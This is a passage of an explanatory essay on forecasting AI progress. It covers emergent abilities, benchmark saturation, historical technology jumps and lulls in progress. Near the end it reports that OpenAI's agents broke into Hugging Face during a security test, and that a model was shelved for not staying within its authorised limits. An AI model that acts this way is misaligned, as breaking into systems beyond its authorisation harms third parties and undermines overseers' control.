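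A benchmark score can also jump while ability rises steadily, if the tasks are similar in difficulty. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year and an AI solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability. If the difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the score rises by 10 percentage points a year for a decade. If they all lie between 45 and 55, the score stays at zero for four and a half years and then reaches 100% within a year. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but designers tend to bunch the difficulties because they want tasks that current models fail.

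### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers began arguing about these effects when large language models started to do things that smaller ones couldn't. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. The paper's graphs plot performance against model size or training compute rather than date, but companies were training larger and larger models, so a jump with size could easily become a jump over time.

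Arithmetic was one of the best-known examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, reports three models' scores on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, got 1% of the sums right. One with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Wei and colleagues also describe a failure that researchers could easily have misread. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, mainly because it was much larger. GPT-3 also stayed at chance at every size on another test, TruthfulQA, but the designers of that test had deliberately chosen questions that GPT-3 got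 wrong.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their claim, that requiring an exact answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

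Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule was the main cause. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If a model gets each token right with probability p, then for an answer of L tokens:

> chance of an exactly correct answer ≈ p^L
>
> expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

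As a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting an exact match on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in direct proportion to the per-token error rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers instead of requiring exact matches, the gains that had looked sudden became gradual. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be right occasionally. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by scoring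 them strictly enough.

In its account of the work, Stanford HAI notes that exact match scores a sum that is one digit out the same as one that is a billion digits out. But Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong tokens can make a large error look small. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. A nearly correct total is also useless to someone who needs the correct one, so usefulness does jump even if the underlying ability improved gradually.

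Stanford HAI went too far when it also concluded from this work that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. To predict the date of a milestone from a smooth error rate, a forecaster has to know how many steps the milestone involves and how reliable each must be. Over 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.5% raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%.

### What remains unpredictable

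Some jumps persist even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Once the loss fell below a certain level, scores on two exam benchmarks began to improve sharply, whether the researchers scored answers by accuracy or by either of two more gradual measures.

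Luck also matters, because training starts from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in this randomness. They then asked the models to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might have seen either a smooth rise or a jump, depending on luck.

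Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a small commercial-style language model after they reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times. With exam questions making up 10% of the training data, some copies scored almost nothing and others at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The low-scoring copies hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

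Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the network by studying ten copies each of language models in five sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each copy, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word influences the next. When the researchers transplanted 16 of the new attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real change in the model, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much chance affects frontier models.

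Progress looks smoother on broader measures. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks in the analysis showed a sharp transition as models got larger, although some scores rose and fell. Because each benchmark averages many questions, a jump on one question hardly changes the average.

Progress can be unpredictable without being sudden. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with better text prediction on only 18. Some of the other 28 showed breakthroughs, while on others scores were noisy, showed no trend or got worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this and related work that better scoring rules reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.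 Forecasters should therefore be more confident about the path of a broad average than about when one narrow skill will appear.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

The largest study of whether AI improves at ordinary work in sudden jumps comes from MIT. In an April 2026 summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech contrasted "crashing waves", in which AI quickly goes from failing at certain tasks to succeeding, with a "rising tide", in which it improves at many tasks at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) present the fuller results from July in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*.

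One study used O*NET, a United States government database of the tasks that make up each occupation, to test 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models answered written examples of 6,648 tasks. People with experience in the relevant occupation gave the answers 60,845 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard.

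Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. For each tenfold increase in the time a person would need, the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell by 0.27. That would lower a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points. Mertens and colleagues compare this with METR's 2025 data, in which the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. The table shows what each rate of decline would mean for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

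| Task length | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The best models improved from about 60% success on 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the task length at which these models reached any fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That sounds like much faster progress than the change in success rates, but both figures come from the same fitted equation:

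> log-odds of success = constant − 0.308 × log₁₀(task length) + 0.411 × years

Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.093. Progress adds 0.411 a year, so it offsets a doubling in 0.093 ÷ 0.411 = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. For a task that starts at a 60% success rate, a year of progress raises the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.816 and the success rate to 69%, a gain of only about nine points, even though task length at a fixed success rate grew about 22-fold a year.

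The doubling time is so short because these models find long tasks barely harder than short ones, and a small improvement therefore lets them achieve the same success rate on much longer tasks. If success fell as steeply with task length as it does in METR's data, the same annual gain in log-odds would produce a doubling time of nine and a half months. To double task length every 2.7 months on that steeper curve, models would have to go from 60% to 86% success on the same tasks in a year. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

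The curve may be flatter partly because a long office task doesn't always require every step to be right. A report with a weak paragraph can still be acceptable, while one wrong line can stop a program from running. But the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as for all tasks together, so the type of work can't explain the whole difference. How the researchers set and scored the tasks probably matters too.

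Every task had to fit into a brief of about 150 words with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Real work that takes a week usually involves files, colleagues and changes of plan. The researchers also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where it estimated that a language model would save less than 10% of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence about physical work, most 3D modelling, or projects in which the AI has to find out what to do.

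The raters' mistakes could also flatten the curve. If they accept 30% of bad answers and reject 10% of good ones, a true fall in success from 80% to 40% would look like a fall from 78% to 54%. Mertens and colleagues think such noise is unlikely to have biased their estimates much, but subtle mistakes are probably harder to spot in answers to longer tasks. They did test the effect of errors in the reported task lengths, and found that the typical error would have to be about 5.5-fold to explain the gap with METR.

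Even a perfect version of this study could miss sudden changes in individual tasks. Each task received only about nine ratings on average, spread across models of different ages. If thousands of tasks each went from failure to success in a single month, but in different months, the average would still rise smoothly, even though a translator or a bookkeeper could see a sudden change in what AI can do in their own work.

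### Benchmarks that filled up within months

Scores on several prominent benchmarks have risen far faster than nine points a year.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Low single digits, spring 2025 | 77.1%, February 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 0.5%, spring 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

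The ARC Prize Foundation designs both ARC tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. One wrong square fails the puzzle. If errors were independent, raising the accuracy per square from 99% to 99.9% on a grid of 100 squares would raise the pass rate from 37% to 90%. In practice, errors mostly occur together, because a model that misunderstands the rule gets many squares wrong. Strict scoring can therefore hide partial understanding, but it can't explain most of the rise to the 77.1% that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached, which also required models to get better at finding rules. The designers chose puzzles that earlier AI had failed, which probably made the rise steeper because the puzzles were closer in difficulty.

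Long chains of steps account for more of the rise on FrontierMath, where a single mistake can spoil the answer to a problem. Suppose all the Tier 4 problems need the same number of steps. Whatever that number is, the error rate per step has to fall about 120-fold for the score to rise from 5% to 97.6%, because ln(0.05) is about 120 times ln(0.976). If the error rate had halved every 130.8 days, the same as the doubling time of METR's horizons since 2023, it would have fallen about ninefold in the 14 months between the two scores, and the score would have reached only about 72%.

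Something else must explain the remaining 25 points or so, and the gap would be larger if the problems varied in difficulty. Mathematical ability may have improved faster than ability on METR's software tasks. The test also changed, as 量子位 reports the early score on the original 50 problems and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI made the corrections in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures.

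ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret because it scores efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. If a model finished every level with the same efficiency, the early score of 0.5% would mean it took 14 times as many actions as a person. The 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July 2026 would mean 1.8 times as many, and Astra's 62.7% in September about 1.3 times. Real models also left levels unfinished, so these multiples are only illustrations.

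Squaring makes early progress nearly invisible, but even without it the scores would have risen from about 7% to 55% and then 79%, which is still a very large improvement in under six months. Some of that rise may come from the games requiring long chains of moves, because a wrong guess about the rules can waste every move that follows. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once they knew what the test looked like. We can't tell from public scores how much of the improvement came from this training and how much from models getting better at learning unfamiliar rules in general.

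The two September scores came from the same model on the same day and differ for another reason: the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. That 37-point gap is larger than the 33-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra. But if Astra finished every level both times, it would have needed only about a quarter more actions with the standard harness, and squaring would have turned that difference into the 37-point gap.

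## How often have other technologies jumped, and what does that suggest for AI?

Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so they can't show how often a technology leaps ahead of its own trend. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers, looked for such leaps in technologies with longer records, including ships, bridges and explosives. It wanted to know how surprised people should be if AI made a sudden leap on the way to human-level ability.

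### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, which calls a jump a discontinuity, calculates its size in years:

> size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly progress − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. Five years ago a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

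Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, catching up after a lull doesn't count as a jump. In the invented 3D figures in the first section, one system stayed at four parts for two years and then reached 32. Its jump is zero because the number of parts doubled three times in the three years since its last improvement.

For an exponential trend, the formula uses logarithms of the values, which can greatly change the result. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, rates explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale. The first nuclear weapons scored about 4,500. If the earlier trend is treated as exponential, it doubled twice in a thousand years, so the jump of about 11 doublings equals about 5,600 years of progress. (AI Impacts'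 fuller data give about 7,000.) If the trend is treated as linear, the same jump equals about three million years.

The steamship SS Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that follows this growth.

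### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. There were 88 such jumps, including 39 of more than a century. Many appeared in sparse or noisy data, where a point far from the line isn't very surprising, so a researcher judged which ones clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that passed this test. The table shows five of them.

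| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
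| A ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

A technology can make a huge jump on one measure without improving on another. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. Grace found that jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The level of detail in AI-generated 3D objects could therefore jump while the cost of a usable game prop barely changed.

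Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

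Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The best chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the most noticeable jump, in 2008, put them about four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at labelling images in 2012 helped start the current era of AI, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier results.

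### Cases chosen because they looked abrupt

We can't use these counts to estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about 90 suggestions from friends, Facebook, Quora and image searches for steep graphs, and kept those it could find data for. Discover Magazine reported that it also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts found a clear, century-sized jump in 32% of its trends, which it treats as an upper bound for technology in general. That bound is rough, because some of the records were short and may have missed jumps.

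The way the cases were selected makes the failures to find a jump more informative. People suggested penicillin because it seemed revolutionary, yet AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis. Earlier treatments had already improved a lot, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take.

Grace ended up thinking that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still uncommon. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year, or about 1% per decade, of a clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at its previous rate. Those jumps still accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

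The ten-year threshold is also very high for a field as fast as AI. If time horizons double every 130.8 days, ten years of progress is about 28 doublings, or a roughly 250-million-fold increase. Even a jump of one year's progress would be a sevenfold increase, which would ruin many plans but fall far below the study's threshold. A better test for AI is to use the same formula without the threshold.

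### The same calculation for AI

The largest recent candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview. That is 5.9 points in 0.23 years. The size of the jump depends on which earlier rate we compare it with:

- at 3.3 points a year: 5.9 ÷ 3.3 − 0.23 = about a year and a half
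- at 8 points a year: 5.9 ÷ 8 − 0.23 = about half a year

Both results are simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's scores, not Epoch AI's own estimates. The slower rate comes from the rise in the record score from 125.8, set by GPT-4 in March 2023, to 130.0, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fifteen months later. The faster rate covers a longer period before April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since that month, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year.

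The slower rate probably makes the jump look too large. If the record had risen by 8 points a year from GPT-4 onwards, it would have reached about 138 by September 2024, two points above o1-preview's score. On that view, o1-preview's gain mostly offset a slow year. The inputs are also uncertain, because Epoch AI's scores differ slightly between editions of the index. An error of one point in the gain would change the answer by almost four months at the slower rate and by about six weeks at 8 points a year.

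The lasting speed-up that Epoch AI found by fitting curves mattered more than the jump. Someone who noticed the jump but assumed progress would return to 8 points a year would have expected a score of about 143 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Grace also noticed this pattern of a jump followed by faster progress.

### Will advanced AI arrive gradually?

Past jumps are only part of the evidence, because advanced AI might be unlike other technologies. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly.

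Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI progress to be gradual because many competitors are working on it. He argues that before anyone has an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will already be making money from one that is nearly as good, so each new system will be only slightly better than its predecessor. The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of innovation, arguing that most progress comes from many small improvements and that one discovery is therefore unlikely to put a single team far ahead of everyone else. AI Impacts' figures mostly support him. In an average trend, 86% of the progress came outside clear century-sized jumps, even though the project had picked trends that looked abrupt.

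Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sharper change. He argues from human evolution that a modest change in design might produce an enormous change in ability. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are just three or four times as large, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He also argues that an AI could lack a few essential pieces and be of little use until a developer supplies the last one. In his view, competition can't guarantee a series of useful intermediate systems, because their existence depends on how intelligence works.

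AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build rockets. If it had been, an animal with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's might have become a somewhat worse scientist than a human, and the gap would look smaller. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to individual intelligence. These points weaken the analogy but don't rule out a similar threshold in AI, since an AI that became good enough to build on its own discoveries might also improve quickly.

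AI Impacts considers 11 arguments for a jump in all. The table summarises five others.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' counterargument |
|---|---|
| AI that improves AI will start a runaway feedback loop | Feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple discovery | People have discovered many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
| Once one advanced AI exists, its owner can make many copies | The copies will replace software that is only slightly worse |
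| An AI that matches people at their best skills will far exceed them at others | People can use AI for the skills it is good at long before it replaces them |
| A small technical gain could cross a threshold and become far more valuable | Developers will spend heavily to cross the threshold, which offsets much of the gain |

The last counterargument is that a jump in performance may come with a jump in price. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeed, the top bullet speed may jump, but the better gun also costs much more. AI Impacts points to nuclear weapons as a possible example. The argument is weaker for software, because a company that has paid to develop a model can sell it cheaply to millions of people.

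AI Impacts finds none of the 11 arguments convincing but considers the question open. It wrote the list before it had finished counting historical jumps and knew of only about five clear cases at the time, so its low starting estimate should probably be slightly higher. The feedback argument has also become stronger. AI Impacts had said that quantitative models showing very fast growth would make it more persuasive, and the AI Futures Project has since built one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is evidence that the feedback loop has started. A doubled pace is still a trend break rather than a jump, though AI Impacts accepts that a fast enough acceleration would feel much like a jump to people living through it.

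Christiano's argument also depends on companies using or selling each system before they build the next. If a company keeps several generations of models to itself, outsiders may see a jump even if progress inside the company was steady.

### New designs without jumps in performance

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a new design with a jump in performance. Transatlantic cables switched from copper wires to optical fibre in the 1980s, yet AI Impacts found that the total amount of data they could carry never jumped ahead by ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1956 and 2018. Similarly, AlexNet learned what to look for in an image, while most earlier AI systems relied on features that people designed, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend.

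A familiar kind of technology can also make a large jump. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells to an altitude of about 25 miles, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but wasn't worth building, because it was inaccurate and carried a small payload.

A new design often starts out worse than the old one and takes the record only once it is slightly better, so the record rises smoothly. The exception is when something prevents the new design from competing until it is already much better. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. But aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic in one flight until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships. Someone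 could have predicted this jump by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the Atlantic record alone.

AI forecasters can make the same mistake if they track only the current best method. Dedicated text-to-3D models still make better characters than language models that build objects with code. But if the language models are improving faster, a forecast based only on the dedicated models will miss the date when the language models overtake them.

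### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term prediction on which they clearly disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, as defined by a rule he set in advance. On the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later confirmed that the AI had to exist before the contest.

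The stakes were credibility, measured in bits. If a forecaster gives an event twice the probability that a rival does and it happens, the forecaster gains log₂ 2, or one bit:

- an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = about 1/8 of a bit to Christiano

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the Manifold question resolved Yes and that Christiano confirmed the result. Others were surprised too. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had given similar odds to Christiano's, and Alex Wei of OpenAI recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he thought a gold medal in 2025 was "really unlikely".

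One bit of evidence is a factor of two, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now consider Yudkowsky's view twice as likely to be right as Christiano's. Christiano had said in advance that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of a very fast transition to advanced AI from 30% to about 50%, which is a slightly larger update. But he had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had been investing in AI for mathematical proofs, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His argument for gradual progress applies to crowded, valuable fields, which this wasn't in 2021. He added that observers could reasonably change their minds very little, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

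AI's progress to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also looks fairly gradual. Google's AlphaProof system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the 2025 models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI therefore sees the medal mainly as a gain in reliability, since each model produced five proofs without gaps in its only attempt.

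Luck also contributed to the gold result, because the 2025 olympiad had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. In a normal year the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won his eighth of a bit. Neither model solved the hardest problem in 2025, as he had expected, but AI solved its equivalent a year later.

The outcome is therefore good evidence that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would get good at mathematics, but weak evidence that progress comes in leaps. A bet on economic growth would test his view more directly. Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling of the world economy before AI ended the world was much more likely if Christiano's picture of the future was right than if his own was. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky would find it very hard to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

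## Why might AI advances come in lulls and bursts, and how can a forecast allow for them?

Large jumps have been rare in other technologies, but even without them, a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone can be wrong. A single ability can stay out of reach for two years and then arrive within a month, even while broad averages of AI progress rise steadily. Some researchers think this pattern is normal.

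### Who expects lulls and bursts

*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) gives two reasons to expect plateaus. Investors could cut their spending if profits don't arrive, or researchers could find that current methods don't suit important tasks and lose time switching to others. Leicht, a policy researcher, thinks any plateau would be temporary, and that progress could then be explosive because computing power would have kept getting cheaper.

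That rebound would be much bigger if the plateau came from stalled methods than if it came from flat spending. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year and that spending on computing power grows about 2.5-fold. After two years of flat spending, companies could buy 2.25 times as much computing power as at the start, compared with about 14 times as much if spending kept growing and only the methods stalled.

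*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from a theory in evolutionary biology, in which long periods of little change alternate with short bursts of rapid change. Its main statistical evidence is the break in the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024, when the index began rising about twice as fast. This is weak evidence for that pattern, because the index rose steadily before the break and has risen steadily since, which is a lasting speed-up rather than a burst between two quiet periods.

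*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence, using records from nine fields, including superconductors and Formula 1. Its AI data cover 10,439 algorithms and 385 tasks. In every field, records came in clusters separated by long gaps, and the longer a record had stood, the longer it was likely to keep standing.

Yin and Wang explain lulls and bursts with a simple model. A solution has many parts, and people usually try to improve one part of the best solution so far. When they succeed, they move on to the next part, where improvement may be easier, so one record often leads quickly to others. Once the easy improvements run out, the record stands until somebody gets lucky or redesigns the whole solution. Their analysis counts every improvement as a record, however small, so a cluster of records isn't always a burst in ability.

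In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) did take the size of advances into account. They followed 29 features of electronic components, such as memory speed, and looked for years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. These spells of rapid progress lasted only one year in 77.8% of cases. When they tried to predict advances in a larger set of 204 features, adding data on competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale didn't improve on forecasts from past advances alone.

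Computing power per dollar depends on many components of this kind, yet Genewein and colleagues describe it as growing at about the same rate for six decades. Overall progress can be smooth even when individual components improve in steps.

### A few big ideas or many small ones

Researchers disagree about whether AI methods improve in steps. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference.

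The exception was the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced in language models, at a range of sizes, and found that its advantage grew with the amount of computing power. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they split the total gain into three factors:

- switching from LSTMs to transformers: 352-fold
- dividing computing power better between model size and training data: 3.7-fold
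- all the other improvements they counted: 2.6-fold

Together these give a roughly 3,400-fold gain. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest.

But the benefits arrived gradually. By their estimate, the transformer's advantage grew from about 77-fold at 2017 computing levels to several hundredfold by 2023, because companies kept training larger models. One discovery produced six years of gains, and spending on computers mostly set the pace. A steady rise in efficiency is therefore poor evidence of a steady supply of new ideas. If companies stopped scaling up their training runs, many of these gains would stop too.

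The 352-fold figure is also extrapolated very far, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used results from models published over the years, credits the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues also attribute the efficiency gains mainly to many small changes. The evidence doesn't settle the question, but a single idea worth two years of progress is enough to make a forecast wrong.

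Conceptual breakthroughs are very hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says they are too rare to forecast by extrapolating past trends. It adds that a breakthrough might take years to have much effect, because some methods' benefits appear only in large models and developers have to adapt these methods to existing hardware.

Bursts may also be getting shorter. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks the number of active research ideas in computer science after AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. Each advance raised the number of ideas the field could support, but activity levelled off sooner and fell more sharply each time. The result for language models is tentative because it rests on only a few years of data. Researchers can lose interest in a topic while engineers are still improving the products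 based on it.

### Computing power and releases that arrive in steps

A company's computing power grows less smoothly than the industry's. Suppose a company opens a new data centre every two years, each 16 times as powerful as the last. Its computing power grows fourfold a year on average, which is roughly how fast the largest training runs have grown. But all of that growth comes in a single jump every two years, when a new data centre opens.

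If three such companies space their data centre openings evenly, one opens every eight months, and each is about 2.5 times as powerful as the one before. Real companies also add machines in stages and improve their software between openings, which makes progress smoother still. New data centres should therefore matter most to someone waiting for one company's product.

Release schedules can have a similar effect. If a company's best internal model doubles its time horizon every four months but the company releases a model only once a year, the public sees no progress for a year and then an eightfold increase. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Of the 20 AI researchers in their interviews who had a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI internal if it can do AI research, and only a fifth expected them to release it. The most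 common reasons for keeping it internal were to stay ahead of competitors and to save scarce computing power for research.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In late September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

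These were lulls in training and release, and they didn't reduce what AI could already do. GPT-6.1 Astra existed whether or not it was on sale. A forecaster should therefore push back the date of a public product by at least the expected length of such a pause, but the date of a first demonstration by much less. Other companies may also keep working during a pause. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

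A long industry-wide pause would delay demonstrations too. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the factors that could hold back AI, but think competition between companies and countries could override it.

### Weak parts that hold back a whole ability

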